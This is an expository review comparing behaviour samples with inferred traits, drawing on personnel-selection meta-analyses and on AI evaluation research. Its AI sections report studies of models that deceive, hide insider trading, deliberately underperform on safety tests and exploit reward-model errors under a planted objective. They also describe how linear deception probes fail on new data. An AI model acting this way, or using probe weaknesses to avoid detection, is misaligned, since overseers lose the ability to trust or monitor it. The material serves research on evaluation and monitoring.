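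Cronbach and Meehl use one scale of the MMPI, a long personality questionnaire, as an example of a psychological trait that shows up in unusually varied behavior. Researchers had built the scale from the answers of hospital patients diagnosed as psychopathic. High scores later turned up among hunters who had carelessly shot someone, pupils whose classmates thought them irresponsible, people who dropped out of school, and professional actors. It is hard to imagine one replica that would cover both the hunters and the actors. Cronbach and Meehl say that any clinician familiar with the questionnaire would have guessed all of these results, though they admit that the theory behind the guesses was sketchy. But guesses reported after the results are known are weak evidence. Forecasts registered in advance, like those of Williams and colleagues, would have been a much better test.

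### Common scales for tasks and abilities

The most developed AI version of this approach deals with abilities. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, put tasks and models on the same scales in four steps:

1. They wrote scoring guides for 18 demands that a question can make, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of natural science. Each runs from level 0 (no demand) to level 5 and above.
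2. A language model, GPT-4o, used the guides to rate 16,108 questions from 20 existing benchmarks. Its ratings correlated at 0.86 on average with levels that five people had agreed on for a sample.
3. They gave the questions to 15 models and plotted each model's success rate against the level of each demand. To isolate one demand, they counted only questions on which no other demand was higher.
4. They fitted a curve to each plot and defined the model's ability as the level at which it succeeds half the time.

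Llama-3.1-405B, a large model from Meta, had an ability score of 4.3 in natural science. It answered 62 per cent of the questions in that plot correctly. Repeating the hardest questions many times in the test would bring its average below 40 per cent, but its ability score would still be 4.3. The ability score depends much less than the percentage on which questions the test includes.

The simplest way to predict a result is to compare the two profiles directly. Suppose a model has abilities (1, 2, 4, 2) and a task has demands (0, 4, 1, 0). The second demand exceeds the second ability, so we expect the model to fail and can say why. For their main results, Zhou and colleagues used a random forest, a more flexible method that combines many decision trees. The forest learns from one model's past results which combinations of demands go with success. The results below are therefore a more direct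 test of how well the demand scales carry over to new questions than of the ability scores.

The measure of accuracy is the AUROC, the chance that the predictor gave a higher probability of success to a randomly chosen question the model answered correctly than to one it got wrong. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. Zhou and colleagues compared their predictor with two that use the question's text, and averaged the results over the 15 models, giving more weight to the more accurate ones.

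| What the predictor uses | Familiar kinds of question | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 18 demand levels and how hard the answer is to guess | 0.839 | 0.810 | 0.747 |
| A numerical summary of the words | 0.805 | 0.740 | 0.480 |
| The full text, read by a fine-tuned language model | 0.840 | 0.788 | 0.692 |

On familiar questions, the fine-tuned language model predicts just as well, but it took about 300 hours of computing for each model studied, compared with 4 seconds for the random forest once the questions had been rated. The scales do better on benchmarks left out of the training data, as people who favour inferred traits would expect. The predicted probabilities were also fairly accurate there, missing the actual success rates by about 4 percentage points on average. However, the ranking became clearly less accurate, most of all for reasoning models, which work through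 a problem in writing before they answer. For OpenAI's o1, the strongest model in the study, the AUROC dropped from 0.853 to 0.710. Zhou and colleagues attribute part of this to a shortage of questions hard enough to make such models fail. Models have improved a great deal since, so the shortage would now be worse.

Prunty and colleagues adapted the method to the workplace. They profiled six AI systems on 18 capabilities, including kinds of memory and social understanding, and asked 410 employees in six occupational fields how important each capability was to their work. They combined the profiles and ratings into a suitability score for each system and task. The employees rated relative importance, not the level that a task requires, so a system could score high and still fall short on the job. Prunty and colleagues therefore recommend using the scores to decide what to try first, then running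 a pilot before making the final decision.

None of this shows whether a model will use its abilities to mislead someone. Zhou and colleagues invite others to add scales for propensities, but it isn't obvious what the levels would be. One could rate situations by how strongly they tempt a model to misbehave, then find the level at which it misbehaves half the time. So far, most of the evidence on propensities comes from a different kind of measure.

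### From contrasting examples to a direction

While a language model reads or writes, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers for every token (a word or part of a word). Researchers can look for a tendency in these numbers as follows:

1. Have the model answer the same questions in two ways, for example honestly and deceptively.
2. Record the numbers at one layer and average them over the tokens of each response.
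3. Average the results over all the honest responses and over all the deceptive ones, then subtract the honest average from the deceptive one. The resulting list of numbers is called a direction.
4. To score a new response, multiply each of its numbers by the corresponding number in the direction and add up the products. This sum is the dot product, and it measures how far the response lies along the direction.

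Real lists contain thousands of numbers, but three are enough to show the arithmetic. If the deceptive responses average (3, 1, 1) and the honest ones average (1, 0, 2), the direction is

(3, 1, 1) − (1, 0, 2) = (2, 1, −1).

A new response with the numbers (2, 2, 1) then scores

2 × 2 + 2 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 5.

By the same calculation, the honest average scores 0 and the deceptive average scores 6, so the new response looks more like the deceptive ones. A linear probe scores responses in much the same way, but a fitting procedure, usually logistic regression, chooses the weights that best separate the labelled examples and turns the score into a probability.

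Researchers call the direction a persona vector when it comes from contrasting responses that show a character trait with responses that don't. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) uses the method to audit openly available models for 53 traits and credits it to Rimsky and colleagues and to Chen and colleagues. *Your LLM, Your Style* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Chen and colleagues found directions for traits including malice, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and a tendency to make things up. Chen and colleagues used these directions to monitor the traits and to strengthen or weaken them.

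Researchers strengthen or weaken a trait by adding a multiple of its direction to the model's internal activity as it writes. If this changes the behaviour, that is evidence that the direction influences the behaviour and doesn't merely accompany it, which a correlation can't show. Liu and colleagues shifted the choices of several openly available models this way. But a direction can affect more than the trait it is named after. The directions they took from final responses also tended to make a model dismissive or lazy, though directions taken from written reasons for each choice worked better.

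Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, tested whether such a direction carries over to new datasets. They had a small model, Llama 3.2-3B, play eight deceptive roles, such as a spin doctor, and seven honest ones, such as a whistleblower. The main direction of variation separated the two groups cleanly. The model's ordinary assistant role, included for comparison, fell close to the honest group. They then used the direction to score responses from five deception datasets they had not used to find it. The scores helped identify deceptive responses, though more on some datasets than on others. A similar direction for sycophancy also carried over to five new datasets.

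A score for one response describes the model's state while it wrote that response, but a disposition also has to last. Liu and colleagues looked for lasting tendencies in models' behaviour with 3,200 situations that each allow two reasonable courses of action. The situations cover 20 patterns of behaviour, such as how well organised a model is or how readily it takes financial risks. Depending on the situation, the model says what it would do itself, advises a user or carries out a task. Within one kind of setting, a model's profile over the 20 patterns was very stable, with a correlation of 0.93 between two halves of the situations. Between settings, the correlation averaged 0.76 and ranged from 0.37 to 0.97. It averaged 0.89 between two kinds of advice but only 0.63 between first-person choices and tasks.

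Even the lower correlations may make the tendencies look more general than they are. Each compares 20 patterns within a single model, so anything nearly all models do will raise it. The correlation of 0.91 in deployment simulation has the same weakness. The results support lasting tendencies, but an evaluator who has measured a tendency while a model gave advice shouldn't assume it will be equally strong when the model acts.

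### Deception probes on unfamiliar data

The best-known result for linear probes comes from *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2025). *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. The researchers told a model to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person, then inserted the same factual statement, such as one about the blue whale, as its response in both cases. They left out the last five tokens so that the probe couldn't just detect whether the finished statement was true. Because only the instruction differed, the probe learned to tell which one the model had received. It then recognised deception in much more elaborate situations, where a model concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on a safety test, with an AUROC above 0.96. Nothing in the training examples resembled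 share dealing or safety tests, so this is the kind of result that an advocate of dispositions would hope for.

Later tests have been less encouraging. Natarajan and colleagues trained a probe with the same pair of instructions on another model, Gemma 2 9B, and applied it to ten datasets. The average AUROC was 0.689. For deliberate underperformance it was 0.518, barely better than guessing. For lies told under pressure about facts the model knew, it was 0.374, so the probe more often gave the higher score to the honest answer. Across 2,000 probes, the wording of the instructions accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in performance.

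Natarajan and colleagues then looked for better wording. The best single probe, which they chose using separate examples, raised the average only to 0.721. They also wrote instructions for particular types of deception, such as concealment or bluffing. Choosing the best of these probes for each dataset gave 0.797, but the choice used the correct answers, so this result shows what is possible rather than what an evaluator would get in practice. When they trained probes on examples from the test dataset itself, nine out of ten scored at least 0.993. The model's activity therefore contains the needed information, but probes trained on other data often miss it. They conclude that evaluators should decide which kind of deception worries them and choose a probe to match. This advice is sensible but gives up some of the breadth that made dispositions attractive.

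von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, investigated what probes detect when they aren't detecting lies. They had three models answer factual questions in their ordinary assistant role and as one of 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the ordinary assistant consistently says. (On this definition, a model that plays a flat-earther at a user's request is lying, which not everyone would accept.)

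At first, the false answers all came with an instruction to play a character and the true ones didn't, so a probe could do well by recognising the instruction. To rule this out, the researchers placed both answers after the same character instruction. They also built a test in which the true answer disobeys an instruction and the false one follows it. For example, if the model is told to add 7 and 6 and put the result in square brackets, the two answers are "(13)" and "[11]". The table gives the AUROC of five probes on Llama 3.3 70B.

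| What researchers trained the probe on | Different instructions | Same instruction | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts stated under honest or dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Role-play with a reason to deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| The model's answer to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Truthful and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
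| Simple facts, including some where the instruction demands a wrong answer | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The first row is a version of the probe that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained on honest and dishonest instructions. Its score falls below chance when both answers share an instruction. The first four probes fail the obedience test, which suggests that they partly detect whether a model is following instructions. von Klinski and colleagues designed the last probe to avoid this problem, so its perfect score in the final column is expected. Its 0.976 is more impressive, because its training examples covered only the locations of cities, Spanish translations and the symbols of chemical elements, yet it still recognised the falsehoods of a flat-earther or a phrenologist. It never scored below 0.90 on any of the three models. There are probably other confusions that nobody has found yet.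 On a newer model, Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe passed this test and two similar ones almost perfectly, but scored 0.171 when both answers shared an instruction.

*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) reports that one kind of deception probe detects whether a model is working under deceptive instructions, not whether it has deceived anyone. Such a probe might flag a model that intended to mislead but happened to give a correct answer. This could help someone infer a disposition, but it makes the probe a poor way to count false statements. The paper also reports that adding four writing styles to the training examples produced probes that worked on unseen styles.

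The AUROC is also a poor guide to how a probe would perform when deception is rare. Suppose that a probe catches every lie about tools, at a rate of 206.8 per 100,000 replies, and wrongly flags only 1 per cent of the other replies. In 100,000 replies, it would flag about 207 lies and 1,000 other replies, so roughly five out of six flags would be false. An evaluator would have to know the probe's error rates in the live product very precisely to forecast a rate from it. Williams and colleagues used replicas to forecast how often a released model would misbehave, but none of these studies uses a probe to do so.

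### Models with a planted objective

An inferred disposition is difficult to check in an ordinary model because nobody knows what the model's disposition really is. Researchers can avoid this problem by training a known disposition into a model. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit errors in reward models, the automated graders that developers use in training. They taught it what the supposed errors were, then trained it to exploit some of them. The model also exploited errors that its training had never rewarded. Researchers could have predicted this from a general aim of pleasing the graders, but not from a list of the behaviours the model had practised.

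Four teams who didn't know about the objective then investigated the model. Three found it by analysing the model's internal activity, provoking it with unusual prompts and searching its training data. The fourth team, which could only talk to the model, did not. This shows that investigators can sometimes identify a hidden tendency and not only its symptoms. The result is weaker evidence for internal measures in particular, because the successful teams also had the training data. A tendency that nobody planted may also leave fewer traces.

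### Does a probe inherit the gaps in its examples?

The main objection to probes is that they depend on the same samples of behaviour they are meant to improve on. Researchers train and test a probe on behaviour that someone has observed and labelled. Even the 0.96 result required someone to build the insider-trading scenario. Without examples of a model quietly sabotaging a rival system, researchers cannot train a probe on such cases or test whether an existing probe would detect them. Skinner's doubt about hidden attributes applies here too.

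Defenders can accept all of this and reply that a probe may still work in situations quite unlike its training examples, just as a thermometer works at temperatures no hand could judge. Yoo and Skapars (2026) tested how far this holds for one small model, Llama-3.1-8B, in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*. They trained a probe only on role-play, and it scored 0.87 and 0.71 on two insider trading datasets and 0.61 on deliberate underperformance, which was the least similar to its training data.

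They then broke down the model's activity during role-play into its 100 main directions of variation, searched for a subset that transferred better, and found that 8 to 15 directions were enough. A probe restricted to these directions, with weights still learned only from role-play, reached 0.93 on the harder trading dataset and 0.83 on underperformance. The role-play examples had therefore contained a more general signal of deception, which ordinary training had mixed with features peculiar to role-play. Mahadik and Skapars similarly found that restricting probes to the three main directions that separated their roles improved performance on most unfamiliar datasets, but sometimes reduced it on familiar ones.

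However, Yoo and Skapars needed labelled examples from the new situation to find the best directions, and an evaluator facing a truly new situation has none. As a substitute for labels, they had a language model judge, from descriptions of the role-play examples, which directions looked most general. This raised the score on the trading dataset from 0.71 to 0.88, close to the best achievable, but on underperformance only from 0.61 to 0.66. An evaluator with a new kind of misbehaviour in mind can't tell in advance whether her gain will be large or small. To find out, she has to produce at least a few examples of the misbehaviour, which means building a small replica.

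## Which approach has predicted people's work better

Work psychologists were checking samples and signs against people's later performance long before anyone tested language models. Their studies usually measure performance by a supervisor's overall rating, so most of the evidence is about how well people do their work. Less of it is about honesty, which is closer to what safety evaluators want to know.

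### From point-to-point theory to a near tie

Asher and Sciarrino's point-to-point theory, put forward in 1974, holds that a test predicts better the more it resembles the job. It implies that a miniature copy of a whole task should predict better than a test of any single ability. Smith describes two possible reasons. First, abilities may interact, so that a mechanic's manual skill is of little use if he misdiagnoses the fault. Having him repair a gearbox would capture that interaction, which adding up separate test scores would miss. Second, a work sample may also reveal working habits, such as whether he checks a part before fitting it.

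Asher and Sciarrino reviewed more than 60 studies. For motor work samples, in which people handle things, 70 per cent of the correlations with job proficiency were 0.40 or higher. For verbal ones, such as writing business letters, the figure was 41 per cent. Verbal samples did better when the outcome was success in training, at 65 per cent compared with 47 per cent for motor samples. This reversal fits the theory if training consists largely of reading and listening, though that is a guess.

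Direct comparisons from the same period also favoured work samples. Campion gave maintenance mechanics four repair and installation tasks and several written tests. Task scores correlated significantly with all three ratings by the mechanics' supervisors, while written test scores did not correlate significantly with any of them. Gordon and Kleinman found that a police work sample predicted training scores in three classes of recruits, while an intelligence test predicted them in only one.

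Single studies can easily mislead, however. In an example from Hunter and Hunter's *Validity and Utility of Alternative Predictors of Job Performance* (1984), interviews correlate 0.11 with performance in every firm, and each study covers 68 people, a typical number at the time. By chance alone, the studies will report correlations from about −0.25 to 0.47, and only 14 per cent will be statistically significant. A reader might wrongly conclude that interviews work in some firms and not in others. Hunter and Hunter therefore averaged the results of hundreds of studies, a method called meta-analysis, and corrected the averages for known distortions where they could.

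The average correlation with job performance was 0.54 for work samples and 0.53 for ability tests, which here combined mental ability with physical coordination. For beginners, whom the employer trains after hiring, ability tests predicted performance better than a job tryout did, at 0.53 against 0.44. This is a problem for point-to-point theory, because no test copies a job more closely than a trial period in it. Beginners' first weeks probably show little of what they will be able to do once they have learned the job. However, the tryout figure came from only 20 correlations, compared with 425 for ability.

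Schmidt and Hunter's 1998 summary became the standard reference. It again put the validity of work samples at 0.54 and that of mental ability tests at 0.51. It treated ability as the central predictor and listed how much each other test improved on predictions from ability alone. But the figure for work samples traced back to Asher and Sciarrino's review, which had serious defects.

In *A meta-analysis of work sample test validity*, Roth, Bobko and McFarland (2005) identified several problems with Asher and Sciarrino's review. The review counted written tests of job knowledge and situational judgement tests as work samples. In some of the studies it covered, the supervisors who rated the workers had seen the test scores or given the test themselves. Roth and colleagues found six correlations contaminated in this way, with an average of 0.69. In other studies, researchers had compared only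 the best and worst thirds of the workers, which exaggerates a correlation. If the correlation for everyone is 0.30, dropping the middle third on the test raises it to about 0.36.

Roth and colleagues excluded all of these and kept only tests in which people carried out actual tasks like those of the job. The average correlation was 0.26. They then corrected for the fact that supervisors' ratings are themselves unreliable. Two supervisors who rate the same worker often disagree, and random error in the ratings hides part of the real relationship. The correction divides the correlation by the square root of the ratings' reliability. With a reliability of 0.60, the usual figure,

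0.26 / √0.60 ≈ 0.34.

Objective measures such as output are more reliable and need a smaller correction, so the overall figure was 0.33, far below 0.54. Only one of the 54 studies tested applicants rather than people who already had the job.

### How a correction inflated the case for ability

The figure for mental ability fell for a different reason. Employers see how people perform only if they hire them, and the scores of people they hire usually vary less than those of applicants. This narrower spread, which psychologists call range restriction, lowers the correlation.

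Take the sales test described earlier, which correlates 0.30 with sales among all applicants. Suppose a firm hires only the top half on that test. The standard deviation of scores among its new staff will be about 0.6 of the applicants' figure. If *u* is that ratio, the correlation among the new staff will be

*u* × *r* / √(1 − *r*² + *u*² × *r*²) = 0.18 / 0.97 ≈ 0.19.

The firm can run the formula backwards to recover 0.30, and nobody disputes that correction.

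Suppose a second firm hires people by interview and gives the sales test to its existing staff later. The interview has narrowed the spread of test scores only slightly. Even if interview and test scores correlate at 0.5, hiring the top half of interviewees leaves the spread at 92% of its original size. If the correlation among this firm's staff is 0.28, applying the first firm's correction raises it to 0.44, almost 50% above the true value.

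Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) argued in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* that researchers had for decades overcorrected for range restriction, the narrowing of scores that occurs when employers hire only people who did well on a test. Researchers estimated the narrowing from the minority of studies that tested applicants, then applied it to all studies. But about 80 per cent of validity studies test existing employees, who were almost never hired on the test in question. In one European review of ability tests, correcting for unreliable ratings raised the average validity from 0.29 to 0.40, and correcting for range restriction raised it to 0.62, although 78 per cent of the studies covered existing employees.

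Schmidt and Hunter's correlation of 0.51 between mental ability and job performance came from a set of US Employment Service studies in which employers had not used the test scores for hiring. The average correlation in those studies was 0.28, and correcting for unreliable ratings raised it to 0.36. The rest of the increase came from assuming that the spread of scores among workers was 0.67 of the spread among applicants. For that to be true, nearly all the employers would have had to reject most applicants and hire using another test that correlated about 0.9 with this one. In a later set of 264 similar studies, the ratio was 0.94.

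Sackett and colleagues left out the correction wherever they saw no sound basis for estimating its size. They argued that a slightly low estimate is better than one that may be much too high.

### What the revised figures favour

The table shows how the averages changed. The revised figures come from *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). The spread is the standard deviation of validity across settings, after allowing for chance. The last column gives the validity that a test should exceed in about nine out of ten settings.

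| Test | 1998 estimate | Revised mean | Spread | Exceeded in nine settings out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| Job knowledge | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| General mental ability | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Integrity | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.02 |

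Sackett and colleagues conclude that this supports the "sample" side of the old debate. The highest-ranked tests are specific to a job, and the more general measures of ability and personality rank below them. The top five also includes biographical questionnaires scored by which answers have predicted success before (0.38), and assessment centres, where management candidates complete simulated tasks (0.33 after a later update).

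The ranking supports asking about the particular job more than it supports copying it. In a structured interview, every applicant answers the same prepared questions, often about what they did in a past situation. The employer hears a report of the behaviour but doesn't observe it. A job knowledge test is also a set of questions, which is why Roth and colleagues did not count it as a work sample. Work samples and assessment centres copy the job most closely, and both score lower, at 0.33.

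Personality questionnaires also predict people's work better when their questions specify the situation, although they are still signs. Questions about emotional stability in general have a validity of 0.09, compared with 0.23 for questions about emotional stability at work. For extraversion, the figures are 0.11 and 0.21.

The comparison closest to the original dispute is between work samples, at 0.33, and mental ability tests, at 0.31. By the calculation used earlier for the sales test, 60.7 of every 100 people in the top half on a work sample would also be in the top half for performance, compared with 60.0 for an ability test. A better argument for work samples is that their predictive power varies less between settings, so an employer runs less risk of using a nearly useless test.

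Work samples also suit only people who already know how to do the job. An employer that trains school leavers to repair telephone exchanges can't test them on repairs before hiring them. Hunter and Hunter's figures for beginners concern this situation, and Sackett and colleagues still regard ability as the best available predictor where training is long and expensive. They add that nobody has yet rechecked the evidence on training for the same correction error.

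### Why critics reject the new ranking

Critics say the revised figure for ability is too low. Kulikowski (2023), in *It takes more than meta-analysis to kill cognitive ability*, points out that people end up in jobs that match their ability even if no employer tests them, because schools sort them and interviews partly reward quick thinking. Workers in any one occupation would then differ less in ability than the people who might apply for it, so some correction would be needed. He also objects that Schmidt and Hunter's 0.51 was for jobs of medium complexity, while the new 0.31 covers jobs of all complexity levels. Ability predicts performance better in more complex jobs, so part of the fall may come from comparing different mixtures of jobs.

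In reply to a critique by Oh, Le and Roth, Sackett and colleagues accept that range restriction can matter in studies of existing employees, but they think it does so only when the original hiring method correlated above about 0.7 with the new test and the employer hired at most one applicant in ten. When they applied the largest correction for indirect restriction that they consider plausible, the correlation with job performance rose from 0.31 to 0.34 for ability tests and from 0.33 to 0.36 for work samples, so the gap stayed the same.

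Sackett and colleagues focus on how far hiring narrows the spread of test scores, which may understate its effect on the correlation between scores and performance. That correlation can fall further than the spread does if the original hiring method was itself good at predicting performance. Suppose a firm hired the top half of applicants on a structured interview with a validity of 0.42, and interview scores correlated 0.30 with scores on an ability test. The spread of ability scores among its staff would shrink by only 3 per cent, but by the standard formula for selection on a third variable, a true validity of 0.30 for the ability test would drop to about 0.24. Few firms hire so systematically, so the typical loss is probably smaller, but it could be more than Sackett and colleagues allow. Work samples would be affected in the same way, but with only one study of applicants, nobody can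 say by how much.

More recent data again lower the correlation between cognitive ability and job performance. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023) covers only studies from this century, with 153 samples and 40,740 people. The average correlation was 0.16, or 0.22 after correction for unreliable ratings and, in the studies that tested applicants, for range restriction. Sackett and colleagues, who cited an early version with a figure of 0.23, say the correlation may have fallen because manufacturing jobs dominated the old data, while modern employers also value cooperation and helpfulness, which depend less on ability.

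This 0.22 is lower than the 0.33 for work samples, but most of the work-sample data are older, so the gap doesn't clearly show that samples predict better. Roth and colleagues divided their studies by date and found a corrected validity of 0.40 for those published up to 1982 and 0.31 for later ones. Validity may have fallen for both kinds of test, so a fair comparison would need new studies of work samples.

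Kulikowski also raises an objection that recalculating or ranking average validities can't settle. Psychologists have a well-developed account of what ability tests measure and of how ability improves performance, mainly by helping people learn the job faster. They are much less sure what a structured interview measures. An employer who doesn't know why an interview works can't easily tell whether it will still work when the job changes. This is the argument for inferred dispositions from the previous section.

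### When a close copy fails

Some of the best evidence against relying on a test's resemblance to the job comes from researchers who favoured work samples. In 1971 Inskeep timed sewing-machine operators at a shirt factory on three tests: aligning pieces of cloth and clipping them in place, threading a row of needles, and sewing along a pattern on a slowed-down production machine. Smith notes that these were almost identical to parts of the operators' real work. The times correlated with the operators' piece-rate earnings at −0.02, −0.06 and −0.08. The correlations were negative, as expected if faster workers earn more, but far too small to be useful for choosing staff.

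Inskeep gave no reason for this result, and Smith suspects that piece-rate earnings were a poor measure of performance. Earnings may also have depended on stamina, or on how hard people chose to work over months of ordinary days, whereas the tests measured their best effort. Whatever the cause, a test can look just like the job and still leave out what separates good workers from bad ones.

A work sample may predict performance for reasons its designers didn't have in mind. Asher and Sciarrino themselves suggested that it might pick out people with more experience, who already know the task and so will do better at first. That may not matter to an employer who wants someone productive next week, but one who wants the person who will be best in three years may reject a talented beginner in favour of a mediocre veteran. Gordon and Kleinman suggested that applicants may also try harder on a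 test that obviously resembles the job, especially if they want that job. The score would then partly measure motivation.

Robertson and Kandola (1982) gave the warning most relevant to anyone who builds replicas. In their review, they looked separately at studies that used a second work sample as the outcome, usually a longer version of the first. The median correlation for decision-making exercises in these studies was 0.75. Similar exercises had a median of only 0.28 in the wider set of studies, where the outcomes included job performance and progress. Robertson and Kandola argued that correlations between two work samples show reliability, meaning that a person gets similar results when tested twice in much the same way, but not validity, because the researcher still has to infer how either test relates to the job.

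An AI developer could make the same mistake by testing a model in a simulated office and then confirming the result in a larger one. Williams and colleagues avoided this by checking their forecasts against live traffic.

### What combining tests adds

Employers rarely have to choose between a sample and a sign, and using both should help if each tells them something the other doesn't. For two tests with validities *r*₁ and *r*₂ that correlate with each other at *r*₁₂, the best weighted combination has a validity of

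R = √[(*r*₁² + *r*₂² − 2 × *r*₁ × *r*₂ × *r*₁₂) / (1 − *r*₁₂²)].

Roth and colleagues found a correlation of 0.32 between work samples and mental ability. With the revised validities of 0.33 for work samples and 0.31 for ability, the formula gives a combined validity of about 0.39, compared with 0.31 for ability alone. In Roth and colleagues' own analysis, which used earlier estimates, adding a work sample to an ability test raised validity by 0.06. Both gains are probably a little too large, because range restriction may have lowered the correlation between the two tests. Military studies that corrected for range restriction found a correlation of 0.48, which would reduce the combined validity to about 0.37.

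Larger combinations of tests predict people's work better. Sackett and colleagues calculated the validity of six tests used together: mental ability, biographical data, conscientiousness, structured interviews, integrity and situational judgement. Their combined validity was 0.61, well above the 0.42 of the best single test. The structured interview received the most weight (0.39), followed by integrity (0.28), biographical data (0.26) and ability (0.23).

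Leaving ability tests out of this combination lowers its validity only from 0.61 to 0.56. On the older estimates, it would have fallen from 0.66 to 0.46. Berry, Lievens and colleagues likewise conclude in *Insights from an updated personnel selection meta-analytic matrix* that dropping ability tests generally reduces validity little or not at all. This matters to employers because ability tests show the largest average difference between Black and White applicants of any common selection test. It also means that a respectable predictor can add little when several others already provide the same information.

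These combined figures come from correlations in different studies, so they describe an imaginary group of applicants who took all six tests. If the disputed corrections are wrong for some of the tests, the weights will be wrong too. The calculation included no work samples, so it can't show how much a replica would add to the other tests.

### From doing the job to behaving honestly

Integrity tests come closest to measuring the kind of disposition that safety evaluators care about. These questionnaires ask about things like attitudes to theft or past dishonesty. Their average validity is 0.31, the same as for tests of mental ability, but it combines two very different results. Sackett and colleagues put the validity at 0.44 in one review of about 7,500 applicants and at 0.18 in another of about 7,100, so an employer has little reason to expect a value near the average. These figures are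 for predicting overall job performance, so they don't show how well the tests predict dishonest acts.

Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May observed dishonest acts directly. *Studies in Deceit* (1928) describes their experiments with more than 10,000 American schoolchildren, who had chances to cheat, lie or steal and thought nobody would find out. In one experiment, pupils marked their own papers with an answer key, unaware that the researchers had already copied their answers. In others, they could peek during a puzzle they were supposed to do with their eyes shut, exaggerate their results in an athletic contest, or keep some coins.

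Hartshorne and May found that children who copied from the answer key on one test tended to do so on another. But the correlation between one kind of dishonesty and another averaged only about 0.23, so copying answers was a weak predictor of stealing coins. The researchers concluded that honesty was mostly a set of separate habits tied to particular situations rather than a single trait.

Walter Mischel extended this argument to personality in general in *Personality and Assessment* (1968). He reported that correlations between trait questionnaires and behaviour measured in some other way seldom exceeded about 0.30. He concluded that broad traits poorly predict what a person will do in a given situation, and that psychologists should pay more attention to the situation itself. But 0.30 is not low by the standards of this field, since the average work sample correlates only 0.26 with performance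 before any correction, so his argument favours samples less than it seems to.

In 1979 Seymour Epstein replied that both Mischel's critics and his supporters had been looking at single acts, which are as unreliable as single exam questions. He had people record their feelings and behaviour every day for several weeks. One day predicted another poorly, but averages over many days agreed well with averages over other days.

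The reason is largely arithmetical. If every pair of single tests correlates at *r*, then the average of *k* tests correlates with the average of *k* others at

*k* × *r* / [1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*].

Hartshorne and May found a correlation of 0.23 between one test of honesty and another. At that level, the average of ten tests would correlate at 0.75 with the average of ten others, because averaging cancels out the peculiarities of each situation and reveals a weak general tendency towards honesty. This supports the use of dispositions, but averaging helps samples as well, since a forecast from deployment simulation is also an average over many thousands of replies.

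Averaging helps much less in predicting a single act. Under the same assumptions, the average of ten tests correlates at only 0.42 with one further test, and even an unlimited number of tests could not raise this above √0.23, or 0.48. Epstein's reply is therefore much more useful for predicting how often a person will cheat over a year than for predicting whether they will cheat next Tuesday.

Mischel and Philip Peake replied in 1982 that psychologists must also distinguish repeated occasions from different situations. They studied conscientious behaviour in college students, such as punctuality and keeping notes in order. When they averaged their observations, each kind of behaviour was stable over time, but the correlations between different kinds remained low. A researcher who gives a child 50 chances to copy answers will therefore learn a lot about how often the child does so, but much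 less about what the child will do with the coins.

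## Whether what a model says about itself predicts what it does

Asking a language model about itself is easy, and the model tends to give similar answers each time. If those answers predicted its behavior, a developer could screen models with a questionnaire before building any replicas. In people, personality questionnaires predict specific acts only weakly. A model's answers can reveal a tendency only if the model has one that lasts from one conversation to the next, which is also in doubt.

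*The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) raised doubts about whether what a model says about itself predicts what it does. Models answered questionnaires on the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism), then made choices in behavioural tasks. Their answers formed orderly profiles, but the profiles did not predict their choices. In a card game that measures risk-taking, the models' behaviour matched their profiles about as often as expected by chance. The match was most consistent on a test of honesty, especially for larger models.

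Models may have no lasting tendencies to report, or the method may have missed them. Broad traits predict specific acts poorly even in people, and the models answered the questionnaire and did the task in separate conversations, so they had no record of their answers when they acted.

### A broad trait or a specific intention

Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, varied both features. They tested 11 models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B, on four tasks. For risk-taking, the model decides how many cards to turn over when some cards bring rewards and others bring penalties. For sycophancy, it answers a moral dilemma, then answers again after seeing someone else's conflicting opinion. The score is how often it switches. For honesty, it answers factual questions and states its confidence, then reviews each answer and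 states its confidence again. The last task, a text version of the Implicit Association Test, measures how strongly the model links social groups with stereotypes.

Before each task, the model answered either a Big Five questionnaire or questions drawn from the theory of planned behaviour. According to this theory, people's intention to do something depends on their attitude to it, the social pressure they feel and how much control they think they have, and the intention leads to the act. A Big Five item might read "I see myself as someone who is cautious". The matching intention item is "When making risky decisions in this card game, I intend to flip cards carefully". In people, such intentions correlate with behaviour at about 0.47, while the correlation between a broad trait and a specific act rarely exceeds 0.20.

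The researchers ran each model under 27 combinations of settings: three levels of randomness, three random seeds and three sets of standing instructions. For each task, they also wrote two versions of the intention questions, describing opposite policies such as avoiding losses and seeking gains. This gave about 54 pairs of self-report and behaviour for each model and task. The correlation therefore measures whether a single model acts differently when it describes itself differently. It is not a validity coefficient, which would measure whether models that call themselves cautious are more cautious than other models.

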